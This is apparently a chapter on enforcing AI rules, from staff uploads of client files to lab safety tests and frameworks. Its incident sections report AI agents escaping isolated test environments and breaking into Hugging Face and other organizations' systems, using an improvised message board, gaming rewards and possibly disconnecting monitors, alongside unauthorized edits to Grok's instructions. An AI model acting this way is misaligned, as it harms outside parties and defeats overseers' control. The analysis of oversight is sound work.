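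Under a model policy, staff report any breach or near breach of the AI rules to an outside recipient within two working days of noticing it. The recipient, who has no other role with the organization, sends the reporter a numbered receipt, tells the organization what happened without naming the reporter, and keeps no record of the reporter's identity. The organization does not try to find out who reported. It does not penalize a slip or an unthinking habit, even if it learns of the breach some other way, as long as the person can show the receipt. Someone who broke a rule on purpose gets a month of reviewed AI use instead of a written warning if they tell the compliance officer before being asked, but they can use this offer only once in two years. The organization never forgives a breach that someone tried to cover up, a false report, a crime, or a deliberate upload while a warning stands.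 If a client has suffered harm, the recipient gives the organization the reporter's name so that the reporter can help put it right, but the organization still judges what the person did and not how it turned out. Within 15 working days, the organization posts what it changed, or why it changed nothing, under the receipt number, and every three months it sends all staff a summary.

The deadline is shorter than the pilots' ten days because a near miss in the air is over in seconds, while an uploaded file stays on someone else's server until somebody asks for it to be deleted. The firm may also have legal deadlines. European data protection law, for example, normally allows 72 hours to notify the regulator of a breach that puts people at risk.

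The firm's promise not to look for the reporter is weaker than NASA's, because the firm has to know which file left to protect the client, and its own records show who opened that file. The adviser must trust the firm not to check, and the firm should treat any manager who does check as having broken the rules. In a lab, whoever receives the reports should also be independent of whoever sets the release date. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that organizations tend to suppress incident reports when the same people play several roles.

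The offer for deliberate breaches follows Kaplow and Shavell, and it works only if the firm already catches enough of them. A written warning costs the adviser about $3,000. If the firm penalizes 3% of breaches, staying silent has an expected cost of $90. The month of review would then have to cost her between $60 and $90, and the firm would probably miss such a narrow range. If the firm penalizes 20%, the range widens to between $60 and $600. A firm with poor detection should therefore start by forgiving slips and add the offer for deliberate breaches later. The two-year limit stops people from routinely uploading and accepting a month of review each time.

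## Checking whether enforcement has changed behavior

If the reporting scheme works, the number of breaches the firm knows about will rise. The count depends on how many breaches happen and on what share of them the firm finds, so

total breaches = breaches found / chance of detection

Suppose the financial adviser's firm finds 40 breaches in a year when it detects 5% of them, and 60 the next year, when it detects 20%. Total breaches would have fallen from 800 to 300, a drop of more than 60%, but a manager who saw only the counts would conclude that enforcement had failed. The growing tally of court filings with invented citations is hard to interpret for the same reason, since it depends on how many are detected as well as how many are filed.

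### Estimating what the firm misses

The firm can estimate the chance of detection, which the formula requires, by planting test cases. A few volunteers upload dummy client files to public chatbots without telling the people who review the flags. If the firm finds 10 of 50 planted uploads, it detects about 20%. But with a sample of 50, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 11% to 33%, so if the firm has found 60 breaches, the total could be anywhere from about 180 to 540.

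Planted cases also cover only the kinds of breach the firm has thought of. If the volunteers all use company laptops, but half of the real uploads happen on phones, where the firm detects 2%, the true chance of detection is 11% instead of 20%, and the total is about 545 uploads instead of 300.

Auditing a random sample of all records, flagged or not, gives a direct estimate of the breach rate. If 6 of 200 records show a breach, the estimated rate is 3%, with a range of about 1.4% to 6.4%. Audits need large samples because breaches are rare. The firm would need about 1,500 records in each period to reliably distinguish a drop from 3% to 1.5% from chance variation. An audit also can't detect breaches that leave no record.

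### Asking people directly

Anonymous surveys can cover phones as well as laptops, but people don't always admit what they did, even when admitting it carries no penalty. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid 250 people on two online marketplaces to complete a survey about drones and recorded their copying and pasting. At the end, they asked participants whether they had used AI and promised that the answer would not affect their pay. On Prolific, the pasting records suggested that five of 150 people had used AI, but nobody admitted it. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, pasting records and admissions together suggested that 83.7% of the people who took the standard version had used AI, but only 38.8% admitted it. Some people may have pasted answers they wrote in another program, so the records don't prove AI use.

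Formal declarations can be even less reliable. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reports that Peking University researchers found only 76 of more than 75,000 scientific papers disclosed using AI writing tools, about one in 40 of the papers they suspected of using them.

Underreporting would matter less if it were constant, because the firm could still follow the trend, but enforcement can change how much staff underreport. Suppose 24% of staff break the rule both before and after the firm introduces penalties, but the share of them who admit it falls from half to a quarter. The survey result would drop from 12% to 6%, and the firm would wrongly conclude that its penalties had halved the breach rate.

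One way around this is to ask people about their peers. For *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas surveyed 338 university students. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did, according to the University of Chicago. The students are one another's peers, so the two figures should roughly agree. The researchers attribute the gap to shame about admitting AI use. Students may also overestimate their peers' use, because a classmate with ChatGPT open is easier to notice than one without it. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two, and that range is too wide for judging a policy.

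### List experiments

A list experiment lets people admit something without anyone knowing they did. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used one with 1,386 undergraduates in Vietnam. A control group saw four harmless statements, such as having received a top mark, and reported only how many applied to them. Another group saw the same four plus a statement that they had cheated with ChatGPT. The control group averaged 1.821 and the other group 2.058. Since students were randomly assigned to the groups, the difference of 0.237 implies that 23.7% had cheated. When the researchers asked the control group directly, 9.6% said yes.

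Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, found almost the same gap among British students. When asked directly, 8.9% admitted cheating with AI, while the list method gave an estimate of 21.9%. Another 9.4% of the students asked directly had used AI but didn't know whether it was cheating, and students who described similar uses disagreed about whether they had cheated. A firm should therefore ask employees about a specific act, such as pasting a client's file into a public chatbot, rather than about "misuse".

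The larger problem is that the harmless statements add random variation, which makes the list estimate less precise. Its standard error (the typical size of a chance error) was 6.5 percentage points, compared with 1.05 for the direct question. Matching the direct question's precision would take about 38 times as many people. A firm that ran two surveys of Newton's size, with about 1,250 people each, could not distinguish a change of less than about 18 points from chance. Estimates for subgroups are even less precise. Nguyen and Goto's figures imply that about minus 10% of newly enrolled women had cheated, which is impossible.

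### Randomized response

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomized response in 1965. In one version, each person tosses a coin, answers yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody else sees the coin, so nobody can tell from a person's yes whether it is true.

Suppose 62% of staff answer yes to "Did you paste client data into an unapproved AI tool this month?" Out of every 100 people, about 50 said yes because of the coin. The other 12 came from the 50 who answered truthfully, and 12 out of 50 is 24%. In general

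share who broke the rule = (share answering yes − 0.5) / 0.5

A yes still reveals a little about the respondent, because 24 of the 62 people who said yes had broken the rule. It raises the chance that someone broke the rule from 24% to 39%. The method is also less precise than a direct question that everyone answers honestly, though more precise than a list. With 400 respondents, its standard error is about 4.9 points, compared with 2.1 for the direct question.

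The estimate is wrong if people ignore the coin. An adviser who followed the rule may not want to say she broke it, even when the coin requires it. If a fifth of the people who should say yes because of the coin say no, the yes answers fall from 62 to 52 in 100 and the estimate drops from 24% to 4%. If 30% do, the estimate is minus 6%.

*More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) tested several versions of the method where the truth was known. About 6,150 people on Mechanical Turk played a dice game for a $2 bonus. In one game, players privately predicted a roll and then reported whether they had been right. Honest players would win one time in six, so the excess of reported wins showed that about 25% had cheated. Direct questioning gave an estimate below 5%, as did a version of randomized response that instructs some people to say yes or no. A newer version, the crosswise model,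 asks only whether a person's answers to a sensitive question and a harmless one are the same. Its estimate was about 15%, partly because it wrongly counted around 11% of the honest players as cheats.

Most other studies cannot detect such errors because they assume that higher estimates are more accurate. *Indirect questioning methods for sensitive survey questions* describes a study of theft among prisoners in which a direct question gave an estimate of 57.6% and a version using playing cards gave 83.3%. The higher figure is plausible, but nobody knew the true rate. An earlier meta-analysis found that randomized response performed better overall, but *Controlling social desirability bias* lists studies in which it did no better than direct questions or gave impossible negative estimates.

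Software could do the randomizing instead, and it would follow the instructions reliably. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) applies randomized response to watermarks, the statistical traces that some models leave in their text, to estimate how common AI use is without exposing individuals. A firm could apply the same method to its logs, so that managers would see a reliable rate for each department but no reliable answer about any one person. That protects staff better than a promise of anonymity, but the logs would not cover AI use on personal phones.

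Höglinger and Jann's experiment also produced direct evidence about deterrence. Other players, chosen at random, needed to roll a six on the survey page, where they could guess that the researchers could see the result. About 5% cheated, compared with 25% when nobody could check, even though no one had threatened a penalty.

### Introducing enforcement in stages

Even if breaches have really fallen, enforcement may not be the cause. The approved tool may have improved, or a deadline may have passed. A firm can separate these causes by starting enforcement in some offices before others. Suppose a firm with 20 offices picks ten at random to begin in January and has the rest begin in July. It audits all 20 in the same way, without recording names. The breach rate falls from 8% to 4% in the first ten offices and from 8% to 7% in the others. About one point of the first group's four-point fall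 is therefore due to something other than enforcement, and the remaining three are due to enforcement.

Choosing by lot which offices go first matters because managers who volunteer probably run more careful offices. The number of offices matters as well as the number of staff, since people in the same office copy one another, so twenty offices of 50 people provide much less information than 1,000 unconnected employees would.

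Some offices will not follow the plan, but the firm should still compare them by the group they were randomly assigned to. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law, randomly chose which hazardous workplaces to inspect. About 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected within four years, while 24% of those not chosen were inspected in the next three, according to Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supported the research. Across 13,251 workplaces, being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3%, which just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Dropping the 20% that were not inspected would have biased the comparison, because workplaces that inspectors cannot find or reach may be unusual in other ways.

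### Checking for displacement

Enforcement may also lead people to commit different breaches instead of complying. In another part of Xu and Malkin's study, the researchers disabled copying and pasting for 51 people on Mechanical Turk. Suspected AI use fell from 83.7% to an estimated 27.5% or more, but the share of people giving useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy, rose to 29.4%. In addition, 13.7% sent no keystroke records, probably because they had disabled the recording software.

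The adviser's firm can check for displacement by looking at how the work is getting done. If logged uploads fall by 80 a week and use of the approved tool rises by 70, staff have probably switched. If use of the approved tool stays flat and client summaries still come out just as fast, staff are probably using their phones instead. An unusual number of files printed or sent to personal email accounts would support that suspicion.

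Breaches can move between teams too. An adviser in an office under enforcement might ask a colleague elsewhere to run a file through a chatbot. If breaches fall by 30 in the first ten offices and rise by 25 in the others, the total has fallen by only 5, but a simple comparison would show a difference of 55. Enforcement in one office can also reduce breaches in others. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017), in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, found that one OSHA inspection cut serious injuries by 2.2% at the same company's other sites over the next four years, and by 7.7% at those in the same region. An effect like that makes enforcement look weaker than it is, because the comparison offices improve too. The firm should therefore keep a few distant offices, which share no staff or clients with the first ten, as a separate comparison.

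### What safety inspections and publicity achieved

Workplace safety regulation offers the best model for measuring the effects of enforcement because researchers can count injuries as well as violations. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were not chosen. Relative to the comparison group, injury rates fell by 9.4% (95% confidence interval: 2.1% to 17.7%) and injury costs fell by 26%. The study found no sign that inspections hurt sales, employment or business survival.

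The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, so a change in how hard inspectors looked for violations could not affect the result. A firm could count client complaints about leaked data in the same way, though these are much rarer than injury claims. The US Department of Labor rated the study's evidence moderate. The researchers did not know the full pool of workplaces from which inspectors had drawn the 409, so they had to choose the comparison group themselves.

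OSHA's lottery let the same team make a cleaner comparison. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries, or 9%, over five years. That is more than the 4% per inspected workplace in the earlier analysis, which covered a shorter period and did not account for inspections in the comparison group. They also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would help most. A firm therefore has reason to direct most of its checks at risky teams, but it should keep a separate random sample to track changes in behavior, because a count from targeted checks would change whenever the targeting did.

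Inspections had no detectable effect on injuries at other companies nearby, but publicity did change other companies' behavior. From 2009, OSHA generally issued a press release when a penalty reached a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Workplaces fined just above and just below the cutoff are much alike, so Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, could treat the press releases as almost random. He found that one release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 inspections would have. Violations at similar workplaces within about three miles fell by 73%, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). In a later talk, Johnson (2022) showed that the effect extended, more weakly, as far as 50 kilometers.

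Publicity probably worked by raising perceived certainty and by threatening employers' standing among their own workers. Compliance didn't improve where unions were weak. A firm can't assume that shaming an adviser would have the same effect as shaming a company, and naming her would discourage others from reporting. It can get some of the benefit by publishing an anonymous account of each case that covers what the person did, how the firm found out and what penalty followed.

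### Measures for a workplace AI rule

The adviser's firm could collect the following measures every six months. Most need only existing records and a few days of the compliance officer's time.

| Measure | Result that calls for a change | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Planted uploads | The firm finds few of them | Detection, starting with the step where most of them disappear |
| Anonymous question: "If 100 colleagues pasted a client's file into a public chatbot, how many would the firm penalize?" | Answers are far below the firm's own estimate | Publicity about past cases |
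| Share of proved breaches that managers penalize | Managers let many of them go | The penalty, which is probably too harsh for them to use |
| Random audit of logged AI use | Deliberate breaches stay common although staff expect a penalty | The penalty, which is too small, or the approved tool, which is too poor |
| Two people judging the same 20 audited cases | They often disagree | The wording of the rule |
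| Requests for exceptions | The firm grants nearly all of them | The rule, which forbids too much |
| Use of the approved tool | Uploads fall, use of the tool stays flat and work is no slower | The approved tool or access to client files, but not the penalty |

If several of these results appear together, the firm should fix the rule first, then the detection, and only then raise the penalty. It should leave a few months between changes so that it can tell which of them worked.

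## Enforcing safety protocols on the staff of an AI lab

A lab team that releases a model without its safety test makes the same calculation as the financial adviser with her client's file, but the team usually gains more from the breach and has less to fear.

A few people at a lab have very wide access. One engineer may be able to change the instructions that a chatbot follows with millions of users. The engineers who run a test often also run the system that records it, so they can easily hide a breach. Because their skills are scarce, dismissed engineers soon find other jobs, and managers hesitate to dismiss them. Following the rules also takes time. An organization that forbids one chatbot can offer its staff an approved one, but a lab can't make up the week that a safety test takes while a rival prepares its own release. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that safety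 work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

The harms are also rare and very large. Suppose a skipped test leads to serious harm once in 1,000 times. The other 999 teams see no harm and conclude that skipping the test was safe. If the lab learns of skipped tests only when harm follows, the chance of detection is 0.1%, and it would take a penalty of more than $10 million to deter an engineer for whom releasing on time is worth $10,000. The lab therefore has to check whether people followed the procedure rather than wait for harm. A lab that releases 20 models a year can check the test record of every one, whereas the adviser's firm, with thousands of uploads, can check only a sample.

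### Which breaches a penalty can prevent

An engineer who switches off a monitor because it slows her job knows the rule and decides alone, so the condition b > p × s describes her choice well. Since she gains only a few hours, a modest penalty will stop her if the lab is likely to notice. An engineer who breaks a rule out of conviction is harder to deter, because he may think the breach is worth losing his job.

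Penalties do little to prevent slips, such as accidentally leaving a test computer connected to the internet when it should be isolated. Under the just culture principle, the right response is to redesign the setup.

Most skipped tests are probably team decisions made under pressure, and in these cases the size of the penalty matters less than who expects to receive it. Suppose ten people agree to release a model untested. The lab discovers 30% of such releases and disciplines one person each time, so each member faces a 3% chance of a penalty. If the penalty would cost that person $200,000, the expected cost is $6,000, less than the $10,000 that releasing on time is worth to each of them. If one named person has to sign a statement that the test took place, her chance of a penalty rises to 30% and her expected cost to $60,000, so she refuses to sign, even though the lab detects no more breaches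 than before.

A signature works only if the person who signs can stop the release. Otherwise the lab has only chosen in advance whom to blame. The manager who set the release date should also face a penalty if he pressed her to sign. The lab can also reduce the gain from skipping a check, for instance by not tying bonuses to release dates or by taking back the time a team saved. Anthropic has shown that a lab can absorb that kind of lost time. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of training on a major model in February 2026, after signs that the model was gaming its rewards. No employee had broken a rule, but discarding the work would equally remove the benefit of a skipped check.

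### What the labs' published rules provide

Labs publish many of their safety rules in frontier safety frameworks, which set out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's is the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first released in September 2023 and revised several times since. OpenAI's is the *Preparedness Framework*, which a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) contains the procedure for reporting breaches of the framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, last revised in April 2026, covers governance in a short section.

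| Lab and type of report | Who may report, and to whom | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: possible breach of the policy | Staff, by name or anonymously, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or an executive who does not report to that officer | Not stated | An investigation, "appropriate and proportional corrective action" and quarterly reports to the board |
| OpenAI: safety concern, including a breach of the *Preparedness Framework* | Employees and contractors, to colleagues, the compliance team or an anonymous line | The compliance team with experts, who may escalate to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee | A check that the right people decided on enough information; no penalty stated |
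| OpenAI: misconduct, including an intentional breach of AI safety policies | The same people, to a manager, HR, lawyers, security, the compliance team or the anonymous line | An investigator, then "the appropriate manager" | Possible discipline |
| Google DeepMind: any breach of the framework | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Anthropic promises to investigate every complaint promptly and document what it finds. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, interprets the policy and receives complaints that someone broke it, so the officer could end up judging their own decision. To guard against this, Anthropic lets staff complain to another recipient and has a board member receive any complaint about the officer. It also promises to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, which raises the chance that somebody notices a false claim in one. In February 2026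 it added a way for staff to ask informally whether something would break the policy (Anthropic, 2026). However, the policy sets no penalties, and "corrective action" could range from a new checklist to dismissal.

Anthropic has also described how it handled some breaches. In 2024 it reviewed its compliance and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic techniques out of others. It judged the risk minimal. The new version of the policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six, which Anthropic said would prevent rushed tests. The change may well have been sensible, but an employee deciding whether to insist on a deadline could also conclude from it that the lab will move a deadline it misses.

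At OpenAI, the outcome of a report depends heavily on how the compliance team classifies it. Breaking an AI safety policy counts as misconduct only if it is intentional or breaks the law. A team that skips a test because it thinks last month's was good enough can say that it made a judgment call, which puts the matter into the safety-concern process, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. Mishandling restricted data, however, is misconduct even when it is careless. An employee can therefore expect a more certain penalty for leaking the news of a skipped test than for skipping it. The difference is partly justified, because experts are more likely to disagree honestly about whether a test was good enough than about whether a file was leaked.

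OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) that it will respond to breaches of its commitments under the EU's code of practice with a remediation plan and, where appropriate, a revised framework. Both measures repair the system but give no individual a reason to expect a penalty.

The governance section of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is three sentences long. It mentions "escalation procedures" and clearly allocated responsibilities but describes neither, and elsewhere the framework leaves release decisions to "the appropriate governance function". An independent review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin. Google can presumably discipline staff under its ordinary employment rules, and it may have detailed internal procedures that its engineers know, but outsiders cannot judge whether breaking the framework has any consequence.

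### Unauthorized changes to Grok

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI manager blamed an employee who had made the change without asking. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had modified the instructions early in the morning, violating company policy and circumventing the required review. It did not publicly name the person or announce a penalty.

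The main failure was in design. xAI had a review rule, but one employee with the right access could get around it, and the February change had already shown that one person could alter the instructions alone. Detection was adequate, because a change to a public chatbot's answers becomes obvious within hours. The severity of punishment may have mattered, but a person who rewrites a chatbot's politics probably acts from conviction and may accept dismissal.

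xAI's remedies mostly fit this diagnosis. It promised checks to stop employees from changing the instructions without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing the instructions, so that outsiders could look for odd additions. That helps only if the published copy is the one that Grok is running, which outsiders can't confirm.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

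In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13, and OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI knew about it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its first security alert came on July 19 and that it made the connection to Hugging Face the next day, about a week after the intrusion ended.

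A staff rule can influence only the people who ran the tests, not the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI's account describes three failures on the staff's side. OpenAI had software that checked its models' reasoning for signs of trouble but did not run it on these tests. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp what that meant. They had the affected system rebuilt and the tests resumed, and by July 8 agents had internet access again.

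Detection was the main weak point. A harsher penalty would have changed little, because OpenAI does not identify anyone who broke a rule. It seems to have permitted tests without the monitoring software, since it began requiring the software for all such tests of its strongest models only afterward. Staff who saw the warning signs in May may not have had a clear duty to report them. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "employee escalation" as one way OpenAI detects incidents, but allowing staff to report concerns is weaker than requiring them to do so in specified circumstances.

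The tests were also badly designed. They included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents kept looking for answers elsewhere instead of giving up. OpenAI later found that models were over 100 times less inclined to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal setup and instructions.

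OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the software using what it learned from the incident. A letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general cites press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. It is unclear from the quoted reports who or what disconnected the systems. A penalty could deter employees from doing so, but if a model did it, OpenAI has a containment problem that staff rules will not solve.

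OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop or restart a run. For the most severe alerts, it expects the people on call to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Violations of this rule should be easy to prove, because the system can record when it sent the alert and when the run stopped. OpenAI does not say what happens to someone who lets the run continue.

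Staff also need to believe that they can escalate concerns safely. Fortune (2026) reports that after OpenAI agents attacked a wiki in a separate incident, unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, which does not directly answer the complaint about executives. If the employees are right, staff who noticed a problem had more to fear from reporting it than from staying silent.

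### Anthropic's test incidents

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during hacking tests. An outside company, Irregular, ran the test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

Anthropic attributes the breach to misconfigured tests and to two faults in the models, which persisted in believing that nothing was real and were willing to do damage to finish a task. The human error was a partner's unintentional mistake, so penalties for Anthropic's staff could have done little to prevent it. The weakness was in the design of the safeguards. Anthropic says it had relied largely on one, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. It now asks partners to check before each test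 that the environment is sealed, to tell the model explicitly what it may not touch, and to monitor the model while it works.

Detection was weak too. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the fact, and it began looking for break-ins when it heard about OpenAI's. Anthropic says it then searched 141,006 past test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found the three incidents. A random 1% sample of those runs would have had only about a 3% chance of including any of the three. To catch rare and serious breaches, a lab needs software that reads every transcript.

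Software does not help if staff dismiss its valid warnings. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice, faster than its staff could vet them. Reviewers dismissed some valid warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use, and Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the incidents. A reviewer who upholds a warning creates work for a colleague and delays training, whereas a wrong dismissal may never be discovered. OpenAI's 30-minute rule creates a similar temptation for the people on call, because they can keep the run going only by calling the alert false.

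A lab can reduce the temptation by having someone else recheck a random sample of dismissals. Suppose reviewers dismiss 200 warnings in a month, and ten of those warnings were valid. A second person who rechecks 40 at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Reviewers who know this have a reason to check warnings properly, even if the only consequence of a wrong dismissal is an awkward conversation.

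### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third person dismissed, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

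OpenAI announced that "a thorough investigation found" that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the break-in. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has not published the specific violations.

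Three researchers dismissed by OpenAI say the company punished them for their safety work. Korbak, whose job included communicating with METR, said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had done so. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said she had been given that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. Balesni said the company had put its near-term interests ahead of safety. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized". These accounts come from *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and ABC News.

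Each side's position is plausible. A lab holds secrets that thieves and foreign governments want, and if safety staff could ignore the rules on sharing information, anyone who leaked could claim a safety motive. Yet someone whose job is to brief an outside investigator has to share sensitive information, and a company that dislikes the results could easily find a message that disclosed too much. OpenAI's written policy protects staff who report to a government authority without telling the company. METR is a private organization, so staff who talk to it depend on OpenAI's permission.

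### What colleagues learn from a disputed penalty

Everyone at OpenAI heard about the dismissals, but general deterrence also requires colleagues to know which acts were punished. If OpenAI is right, colleagues should become more careful with sensitive information, but they do not know whether the fault lay in what the three employees shared, with whom, or how. People who deal with outside investigators may share less of everything. If they think careful sharing is now as risky as careless sharing, the penalty discourages cooperation with investigators without making anyone more careful.

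Colleagues who believe the researchers will learn to keep quiet, and the belief doesn't have to be strong. Imagine an engineer who knows that her team skipped a safety test. Staying silent would trouble her as much as losing $2,000, while losing her job would cost her $200,000, so she will speak up if she thinks the chance of dismissal for doing so is below 1%. Before October she put it at 0.2%. She now thinks that if OpenAI's account is true the chance is still 0.2%, but that if the researchers' account is true it is 5%. With x as the probability she gives to the researchers' account, she stays silent when

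x × 5% + (1 − x) × 0.2% > 1%

which is true once x exceeds about 17%. She can think OpenAI is very probably telling the truth and still say nothing. A severe penalty with a disputed reason can therefore silence people even when the employer was right to impose it, and a lab that relies on staff to notice skipped tests loses some of its ability to detect them.

A lighter penalty would have done less of this damage. If the worst she risked was a warning that would cost her $10,000, she would keep silent only if she thought the chance of getting one was above 20%. This is a good reason for a lab to be sure of the evidence before dismissing anyone who works with outside investigators, though not a reason to keep someone who leaked secrets on purpose.

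Public statements will not settle the dispute, because either side would make the same ones whether or not they were true. Records could.

| Record | Would support OpenAI | Would support the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to Korbak about METR, and what he sent | He shared material that the instructions excluded | The instructions allowed everything he shared |
| Logs of the executive's mailbox, and Wang's request to IT | She read messages unrelated to recruiting | She asked IT to end her access and did not use it afterward |
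| Material that Balesni shared with other companies | It contained sensitive details | He had removed them, as the letter says |
| Date and cause of the investigation | A specific leak or security alert, before any disagreement | A disagreement about METR or about monitoring models |
| Penalties for similar breaches by other staff | Others also lost their jobs | Others got a warning |

The last row matters most because the three researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI enforces only against people it finds inconvenient. In that case, the earlier rows would support OpenAI, but the researchers' complaint would still be justified. Only OpenAI has the records of other cases. It has fair reasons not to publish personnel files, but with the researchers' consent an outside lawyer could read them and report whether the penalties were consistent. Until that happens, outsiders have no good basis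 for choosing between the two accounts.

A lab can prevent some of these disputes by giving permission in writing beforehand. Anthropic, for example, signed an agreement with METR under which employees may share confidential information about the company's own incidents. An employee can use such an agreement to prove that a disclosure was allowed, and an employer can use it to prove that someone it dismissed went beyond what was allowed.

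## Holding an AI lab to the safety rules it wrote

An engineer who skips a safety test answers to her managers, but hardly anyone inside a lab can overrule its leaders when they release a model without a safeguard that their own frontier safety framework requires. The leaders decide whether anybody investigates, what the framework's wording means and whether anyone is punished for the breach, so they influence every term in certainty = d × q × e. They also gain from the release, so they have little reason to investigate, much like Franckx's inspector, who never checks because he gains too little from catching a breach.

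Leaders can also rewrite the rule, which the financial adviser can't do. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, or about $1.3 billion a week. Suppose a new model would add 2% to the revenue of a lab that size. A test that delays the release by a week then costs about $26 million in sales, and the lab has three options:

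cost of running the test = $26 million

cost of skipping it = p × s

cost of rewriting the rule first = r

Here r is the amount the lab loses from criticism when it revises the rule. If r is $5 million, no penalty for skipping the test will make the lab run it, because the lab does better to rewrite the rule once the expected penalty, p × s, exceeds $5 million. Penalties for breaches therefore work only if the lab also loses enough by weakening its framework, and it loses little if nobody notices the change.

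### How labs change their frameworks

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, strength, disclosure, consequence or the person responsible. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the lab's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

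The eight pairs that came with such an account contained 392 material changes. A reader could identify 140 of them (36%) from the account. For another 134 (34%), the lab mentioned only a broad class of changes, for example that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive. The lab did not mention the remaining 118 (30%) at all. The other four pairs came from xAI, which published no account of its revisions.

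Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. If the 173 new commitments are also counted as changes, weakenings make up a little under half of the total. Labs failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for instance, used to define one threshold as a doubling of the pace of AI research relative to 2020–2024. It changed this to a substantial acceleration over "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

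Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the labs in the study. Two other Claude models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a lab had announced a change fully or only in part, but rarely about whether it had mentioned the change at all. The 30% figure for unmentioned changes is therefore more reliable than the 64% figure, which also includes partly announced changes. Zhu does not claim that labs hide changes on purpose, since people who write a changelog may be proudest of what they added.

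Zhu proposes that labs list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. Anthropic comes closest, publishing redlines (copies with every edit marked) for most of its revisions. A waiting period would further raise the cost of weakening a framework. If a weaker rule took effect only 60 days after publication, a lab that rewrote a rule to avoid a one-week test would have to delay its model's release by more than eight weeks, which would cost about $220 million in the example. A lab with a good reason to revise could still do so.

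### Anthropic's 2026 revision and a model OpenAI shelved

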